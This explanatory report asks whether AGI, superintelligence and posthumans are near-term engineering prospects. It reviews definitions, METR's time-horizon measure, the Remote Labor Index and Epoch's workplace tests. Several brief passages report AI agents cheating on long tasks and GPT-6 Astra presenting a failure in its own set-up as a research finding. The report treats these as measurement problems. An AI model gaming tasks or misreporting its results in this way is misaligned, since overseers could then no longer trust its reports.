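# Are posthuman or superintelligent beings a near-term engineering possibility or still speculation?

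## What the terms mean and how to tell engineering from speculation

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive fields. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose abilities or way of living lie far outside the present human range. For most of the twentieth century both ideas belonged to philosophy, futurology and fiction, but that has changed, at least for machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes human-level AI as having gone within a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. But an organisation can aim at something nobody knows how to build, and people disagree about whether human-level AI is an example. Their disagreement is about the near term,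 meaning the ten years from now, December 2026, to the end of 2036.

### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and could take over essentially any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

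Definitions differ over which people and which tasks count. Genewein and colleagues require a system to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Forecasters often use a test based on jobs. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI by human-level ability and explicitly excludes economic value.

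Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and comparing each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, while one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone. Two forecasters who use these different thresholds can give dates years apart even if they expect the same machines.

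*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people vary by education, culture and available tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. This is a fair objection to the phrase as a mathematical definition, but it matters less in practice, provided whoever uses the phrase specifies which people and which tasks they mean.

### Superintelligence, and being superhuman at one thing

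The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its first well-known form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that the machine would exist within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong about the date, but he also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks.

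The definition now in common use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, from dealing with other people to wisdom and original scientific work. It could run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they are worse than one brain at many tasks. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

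Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology. Otherwise the human baseline would keep rising as people used AI, and in the extreme case they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. A machine that outperformed any living scientist, but not a whole research field, would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's.

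Neither test concerns excellence in one field. Chess programs have played better than human champions for about two decades, but they cannot read an X-ray or draft a contract. A widely used grid by Morris and colleagues, reprinted in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), grades performance on one axis and generality on the other. The chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are in the top row for performance but in the column for narrow systems, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2024 the cell for systems both superhuman and general was marked "not yet achieved".

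Today's large models are hard to place on the grid because they cover a very wide range of tasks and surpass most people at many of them, yet fall short at others. Genewein and colleagues conclude from this unevenness that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because its weakest abilities will be the last to reach the human level.

A recent change in US government usage has made the terms more confusing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reported. The legal scope stays the same, so "SI" in a federal document means ordinary AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the statutory wording, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations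 or decisions towards objectives that people set. This includes a program that recommends films.

### Posthumans and transhumanism

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity". By this he means a general capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technological means. He lists three:

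- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as understanding music or mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and to other people.

A being needs to exceed the human maximum in only one capacity to count as posthuman, so someone still vigorous at 170 would qualify even with an ordinary mind and ordinary moods. The maximum is the best that any living person can attain. A drug that restores a failing memory to normal therefore does not count, and neither does one that raises an average memory to a champion's level. The definition does not specify ancestry, so a superintelligent machine could meet it through cognition alone, if one is willing to call the machine a being. This is why the subjects of posthumans and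 superintelligence overlap.

Bostrom argues in the paper that some posthuman lives would be very good. He sorts the objections into levels, starting with "It can't be done" and "It is too difficult/costly", and sets these two aside to discuss the value of such lives. The standard definition therefore comes from a work that deliberately leaves open whether anyone could make a posthuman. Bostrom also concedes that the word often confuses more than it clarifies. Some philosophers use it to mean a changed understanding of what a human is, without referring to any enhanced being.

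*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, by Bostrom, describes transhumanism as the view that enhancement technologies should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over which to use on themselves. Opponents, whom Bostrom calls bioconservatives, generally reject using technology to modify human nature, often because they fear for human dignity. Either side could be right about the ethics whether or not the technology ever works.

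### How companies make and run current AI models

A current model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragment more likely. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can often check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. Training strengthens the patterns that led to success. Finally, engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line and letting it work through a task in many steps.

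The third step complicates any claim about how capable "the model" is. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge the drawback that the measured intelligence then depends partly on the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Technology readiness levels

Engineers can rate how close a technology is to use with technology readiness levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s and space agencies and defence departments still use. National Academies Press' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* defines nine levels. At level 1, someone has observed and reported the basic principles. Level 3 is a proof of concept, level 6 is a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment, and level 9 is a system proven through successful missions.

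The scale suits a heat shield very well but software less well. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* notes that information systems need more precise categories. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) finds that the levels, designed mainly for hardware, fall short even for narrow military AI such as target recognition.

AGI and posthumans are harder to rate because nobody has agreed on a specification for either. Level 6 requires a prototype, but without a specification it is unclear what the prototype has to do. A chess program is at level 9 as a chess player but has no obvious level as a general intelligence. *RAIL* (2026), a proposal for rating the readiness of AI, draws on earlier work by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, which showed that a readiness level for AI means little until someone specifies how general the system has to be. Definitions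 of AGI differ on how general that is.

### Five questions

Looser questions can do some of the same work without a finished specification:

1. Does a smaller or partial version work?
2. Is there a measured quantity with a trend?
3. Are the missing steps named, with a known method for each?
4. Is there a funded effort with dated goals?
5. What result would show that it is failing?

Crewed flight to the Moon in 1961 shows what good answers look like. When President Kennedy asked Congress that May to commit to a landing by the end of the decade, the United States had about fifteen minutes of experience with people in space. But Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth in April, and a Soviet probe had struck the Moon in 1959. The mass that rockets could put into orbit had grown from 84 kilograms for Sputnik in 1957 to nearly five tonnes for Gagarin's craft. Engineers could list what they lacked: a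 much larger rocket, a way to join two craft in space, a landing vehicle, and a heat shield for a return at eleven kilometres a second. They had not yet chosen the route, and some of the items proved very hard, but all of them extended physics and machinery that engineers already understood. Congress funded the programme, and the deadline was public, so failure would have been visible. Unstable combustion destroyed early test engines for the Moon rocket, and the programme would have missed its deadline if engineers had not fixed the problem. Two astronauts landed in July 1969.

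Crewed flight to another star breaks no law of physics. The nearest star is a little over four light-years away, and Voyager 1, the fastest craft now leaving the Solar System, would take roughly 75,000 years to travel that far. It left Earth in 1977 and nothing launched since has overtaken it, so there is no upward trend to extend. Designers can name the missing parts, such as a fusion engine and life support that runs for generations, but nobody has built either or knows a reliable way to. No agency has a budget and a date for the trip, and without a schedule, no result in the next ten years could count as a setback.

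Most real cases lie between these two, and each question can mislead if the answer comes too easily.

A partial version of a technology is good evidence that the full version can be built only when the remaining work is similar to the work already done. Orbiting the Earth was a large part of going to the Moon, but playing chess turned out to be a smaller part of general intelligence than many early AI researchers had hoped.

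A trend can mislead when it tracks only one ingredient of a goal. In 1998 Bostrom estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second by multiplying its 100 billion neurons by their connections and firing rates. A lower estimate, which the roboticist Hans Moravec derived from the retina, was 10<sup>14</sup>. Bostrom forecast that if processor speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The forecast held up well, and supercomputers passed the higher figure in the late 2010s. But it covered only hardware, and Bostrom had arguments but no comparable number for when the software would arrive.

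The modern counterpart of his calculation is "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms to get roughly tenfold growth a year. They acknowledge that it is harder to predict how that growth will turn into ability.

People can also name a route to superintelligence before anyone knows how to follow it. The same study lists four routes from AGI: larger systems of the present kind, new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Developers know how to attempt the first, whether or not it will be enough. New paradigms would require discoveries that nobody has made yet.

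Funding is probably the weakest of the five kinds of evidence, because it shows what backers believe, and backers can be wrong. European courts, for example, paid alchemists for centuries. Goals with deadlines are stronger evidence because outsiders can check whether they are met.

A claim can be checked only if its goal stays fixed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when AGI means outperforming people on a set of tasks, whoever makes the claim usually chooses the tasks and can add or remove some afterwards. A sceptic can also change the goal, by adding a new requirement each time a machine meets the last one. An answer to the fifth question is therefore most useful when someone wrote it down before the result was known.

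## The length of task an AI agent can complete

The second of the five questions is whether there is a measured quantity with a trend. For AI agents, the best-known one is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025.

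Ordinary benchmarks do not show a long-term trend, because models soon reach the top score on each one and their scores on its harder replacement cannot be compared with the old scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how measuring a task's difficulty by the time it takes a person avoids this problem. A task that takes an hour counts as harder than one that takes a minute, whichever test it comes from.

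### How METR measures it

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest take about 30 hours. The measurement has four steps:

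1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to very slow attempts. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. An agent attempts each task about eight times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
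4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

where p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate: h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. For 80% this is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

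The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These values imply that β is about 0.58. With that β, the curve predicts that the model succeeds on about 96% of one-minute tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has a similar gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, but it then found that a term in its fitting procedure had been making every curve too shallow. METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) gives a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

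*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For the two Claude models, it is closer to an eleventh. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

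A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### The trend

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

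Time Horizon 1.1, a revision METR (2026) published in January, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 2<sup>12/7</sup>, or about 3.3, each year, and a doubling every 4.3 months multiplies it by 2<sup>12/4.3</sup>, or about 7. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 380 and the faster one by about 16,000, so forecasts depend heavily on which doubling period the forecaster chooses. The table gives METR's estimates on the enlarged task set. The last row is from March 2026, after the correction to the fitting procedure.

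| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h to 66 h |

Some of the acceleration comes from switching to a new set of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models did not change.

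The rest may be specific to certain kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, including METR's time horizon, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Most of those were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which AI companies train on heavily, so a company could do well on METR's chart without aiming to.

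*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, estimates recent growth at about ten times a year but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep growing quickly once it is large.

### Where the task set runs out

Fitting the curve well requires both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails, and by early 2026 METR had too few tasks that models failed. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". No task is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

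This explains the very wide interval for Opus 4.6. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the jump from earlier models could be real or a statistical artefact.

METR's March note shows that small choices can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

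Better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's headline figure, the 50% horizon. In another test in the note, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve would have dropped more steeply and crossed 50% sooner. Its 80% horizon, though, would have nearly doubled.

The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

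On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads the model's 80% horizon from the chart as four hours (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). By August METR had added no later model, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. METR warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

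METR has been using other tests for newer models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, including training a small language model quickly and judging conceptual arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and are also "getting harder to measure".

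On some kinds of work, agents clearly exceed the top of the old scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes the MirrorCode benchmark, in which an agent must rebuild a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions that would take a person weeks. They did much worse on challenges requiring strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries. METR also found that some apparently successful runs on long tasks involved cheating, so a reviewer has to check each apparent success before counting it.

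A newer METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", uses money instead of time: it is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%. The best expenditure horizon was about $3,300. This is much less impressive than weeks of programming, probably because the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements.

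### From a long horizon to a human worker

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and reached a central estimate of mid-2029 for a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. From Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026, one month is 3.8 doublings away, which would take until spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, or mid-2027 at 4.3 months. Both dates are well within the near term, but they concern tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues state that a system with a one-month horizon would not necessarily match people at everything they can do in a month. Second Thoughts argues that the study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

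One reason for caution is that METR timed people who were new to the work. In a small experiment on real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. On that evidence, an eight-hour task on METR's scale might take an experienced insider about 30 to 90 minutes.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each one is self-contained, has a goal that software can check, and involves no work with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the work, and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. Witkin therefore goes too far in claiming, in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample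 of people so small and biased, that almost nothing can be learned from the results about the automation of knowledge work. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the similar rate of improvement may not extend to work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

Many jobs also need more than 50% or 80% reliability. In METR's January note on limitations, Thomas Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each length range, which is more than METR's entire set.

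Time horizons differ greatly between fields. The same note reports that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In a separate set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a model's chance of completing a job and the job's price, which should roughly follow the hours it takes. Kwa writes that he still does not know why the two were not related.

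The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether (Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*). Ord's paper gives examples that support part of the objection: AI fails at some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, and quickly does some things that would take a person an extremely long time. But human time accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in models' average success on METR's tasks, so it is a useful measure for those tasks, though a doubtful one for very different tasks.

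There is also no agreement on which horizon would equal a human worker. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would describe an AI that can replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback at all. METR's tasks involve no such feedback, so results on them can't answer this. Kwa and colleagues add that an AGI might have an infinite horizon, because it would do at least as well as people on tasks of any length.

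*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* suggests comparing an agent's success rate with that of the people METR timed. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks. METR excludes failed attempts when calculating how long tasks take people, because many failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

The suggested comparison gives very unstable answers. In its follow-up, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the fitted curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and for people cross at the figure in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves cross at 35.9 minutes.

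### Why the slope may matter more than the level

Kwa replies to many of these criticisms that the important result was always the rate of growth rather than the exact horizon of any one model. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score, so it moves the whole trend line up but changes its slope much less. If METR's horizons are ten times too long, the true horizons are 3.3 doublings behind, which delays any given milestone by about 23 months at the slower rate of growth and 14 months at the faster one. A hundredfold error would delay it by less than four years at the slower rate. Skills such as operating a computer by sight could therefore reach the present software level well before the end of 2036, if they improve as fast.

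METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, which supports this reply. Naam offers evidence against it. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for flawed tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those projections imply.

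Staff at these companies know their own projects, and METR's experiment with contractors suggests that this familiarity alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18 in the difference in level. The slower growth is a more serious challenge to METR's trend, because lowering the line would not fix a widening gap. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continues in ordinary work, METR's slope will be a poor guide to when AI can do that work.

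Small changes in the assumed shape of future growth also have large effects. Kwa notes that changing one such parameter can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Project's model, which a later section examines.

A doubling time much longer than eight months would count against the 2025 paper, which gives that result a low probability. Checking this for current models requires tasks that take people well over 30 hours, with times from people who have completed them. For a one-month task, each human attempt would cost METR about a month's pay.

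## AI on paid professional work

Software can check the results of METR's tasks, but not of most professional work, which has to be acceptable to the person paying for it. Several groups now give AI agents real jobs and judge the results by that standard.

### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest of these tests uses projects that freelancers had already completed. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, paying an average of $41 per sample. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 jobs on the site and earned an average of about $23,000 there. The researchers, most of them from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they collected and added a few dozen from elsewhere, for a total of 240. Each project consists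 of a written brief, the necessary files, and the professional's finished work.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including video, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. One project was to make five short 3D animations advertising earbuds, and another was to produce three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The averages are much higher, at $633 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects were very large. The highest price was $22,500, and the longest job took 450 hours. Most of these figures come from the freelancers.

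The researchers left out projects that need a team or a conversation with the client, which probably makes the index easier than freelancing as a whole. But they also left out most kinds of writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, which lowers the score. AI could therefore score 100% without being able to do all remote work, or score near zero while still being able to do more than a tiny share of it.

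Each agent receives the brief and the files, is told not to ask questions, and submits its work once. Trained evaluators compare the submission with the professional's version. A project counts as automated if most of them judge that the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's version has small flaws, the evaluators forgive similar flaws in the AI's. The researchers first tried a detailed marking scheme for each project, but found that work could satisfy its items and still fall below a professional standard.

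The judging seems to have been sound. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, and the researchers rechecked every success. They also re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

At launch in October 2025, Manus did best, completing 2.5% of the projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1%, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. When the evaluators compared the agents' work directly, however, newer models generally beat older ones, even on projects that none of them could yet finish.

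Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18%, and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that looked different from one view to the next. A person would notice either mistake by looking at the result, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work. The successes included sound effects for a video game, advertisements, logos, reports and interactive charts.

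### What 41.3% means for a client

The score rose quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, thirteen months after the index appeared. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Some of the rise since 2025 may come from giving agents more computing power per project, since the original attempts cost only $2.34 on average.

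A client who gives Fable 5.2 a project like these has about a two-in-five chance of receiving work as good as a professional's. The client does not know beforehand which projects will succeed, so somebody has to check every result and hire a freelancer when the AI fails.

Suppose a freelancer charges H, the AI succeeds with probability p, and one AI attempt plus the checking costs c. Trying the AI first, and hiring the freelancer only if it fails, costs c + (1 − p)H on average, so it saves money whenever c is less than pH. On a $200 project, it makes sense to spend up to $5 on the attempt and the check if the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, and up to about $83 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time.

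The evaluators took 11 minutes on average to judge a submission, which costs about $4 at the index's average pay of roughly $22 an hour. At that cost, trying the 2025 agents would have lost money on a typical project, while trying Fable 5.2 could save a good deal. The real saving is probably smaller, because clients do not have a professional's version to compare against, as the evaluators did, so they would take longer to check the work and would miss more faults. If the AI still does better on cheap projects than on expensive ones, its share of the money will also be lower than 41.3%.

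However, the index allows no revisions. Clients routinely ask freelancers for changes, and some of the failed 58.7% might need only one round of revisions. A client who handed over all such work without checking the results would still get something unacceptable more than half the time.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Employers usually need acceptable results more often than two times in five. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

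Epoch's staff marked the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count a 65% score as a failed task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. They also warn that meeting 65% of the requirements may not mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the models may be meeting the easier ones.

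When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes self-review a less effective fix.

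Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch's staff may be stricter about their own charts and reports than an outside client would be. But Epoch does use this standard to make decisions. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

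### Code that a maintainer would accept

AI agents are strongest at programming, but there too a result can pass every test and still be unwelcome. The maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes to merge into it, also cares whether the code is clear and follows the project's conventions. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, ask whether the maintainer would merge an AI's change.

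Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how an early version of the benchmark works. An agent receives the code of a real open-source project and one hard problem to fix. Graders run tests the agent has not seen and apply a maintainer's checklist, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, tidiness and house style. Epoch reviewed that version but did not have enough information to judge its quality.

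AI models can score much lower on a benchmark with a higher standard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026 on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark of real programming problems, but 29.3% on the first FrontierCode, which has a higher standard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%, respectively. The two benchmarks also use different problems, so the higher standard may not explain the whole gap.

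In Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 had the best score on FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, at 49.1%. The comparison does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about a week later.

### Why index scores and usable work come apart

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, but they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Even among models with different ECI scores, a one-point difference in ECI does not correspond to a fixed difference in finished work. The ECI scores in the table come from Mantell and Stewart and from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the figures for the other two tests come from Anthropic.

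| Model | ECI | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% | 32.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | 49.1% |

An increase from 166 to 169 on the ECI corresponds to a gain of about three points on the Remote Labor Index, and a further increase to 174 corresponds to a gain of twenty.

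Part of the explanation is that benchmarks often give credit for each correct answer, while a client usually needs every part of a job to be right. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with probability q. Its chance of completing the whole job is q<sup>10</sup>, which is about 1% when q is 65%, 14% when q is 82%, and 60% when q is 95%. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an agent can improve steadily for a long time while completing almost no jobs, then start completing many within a year. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have roughly followed this pattern.

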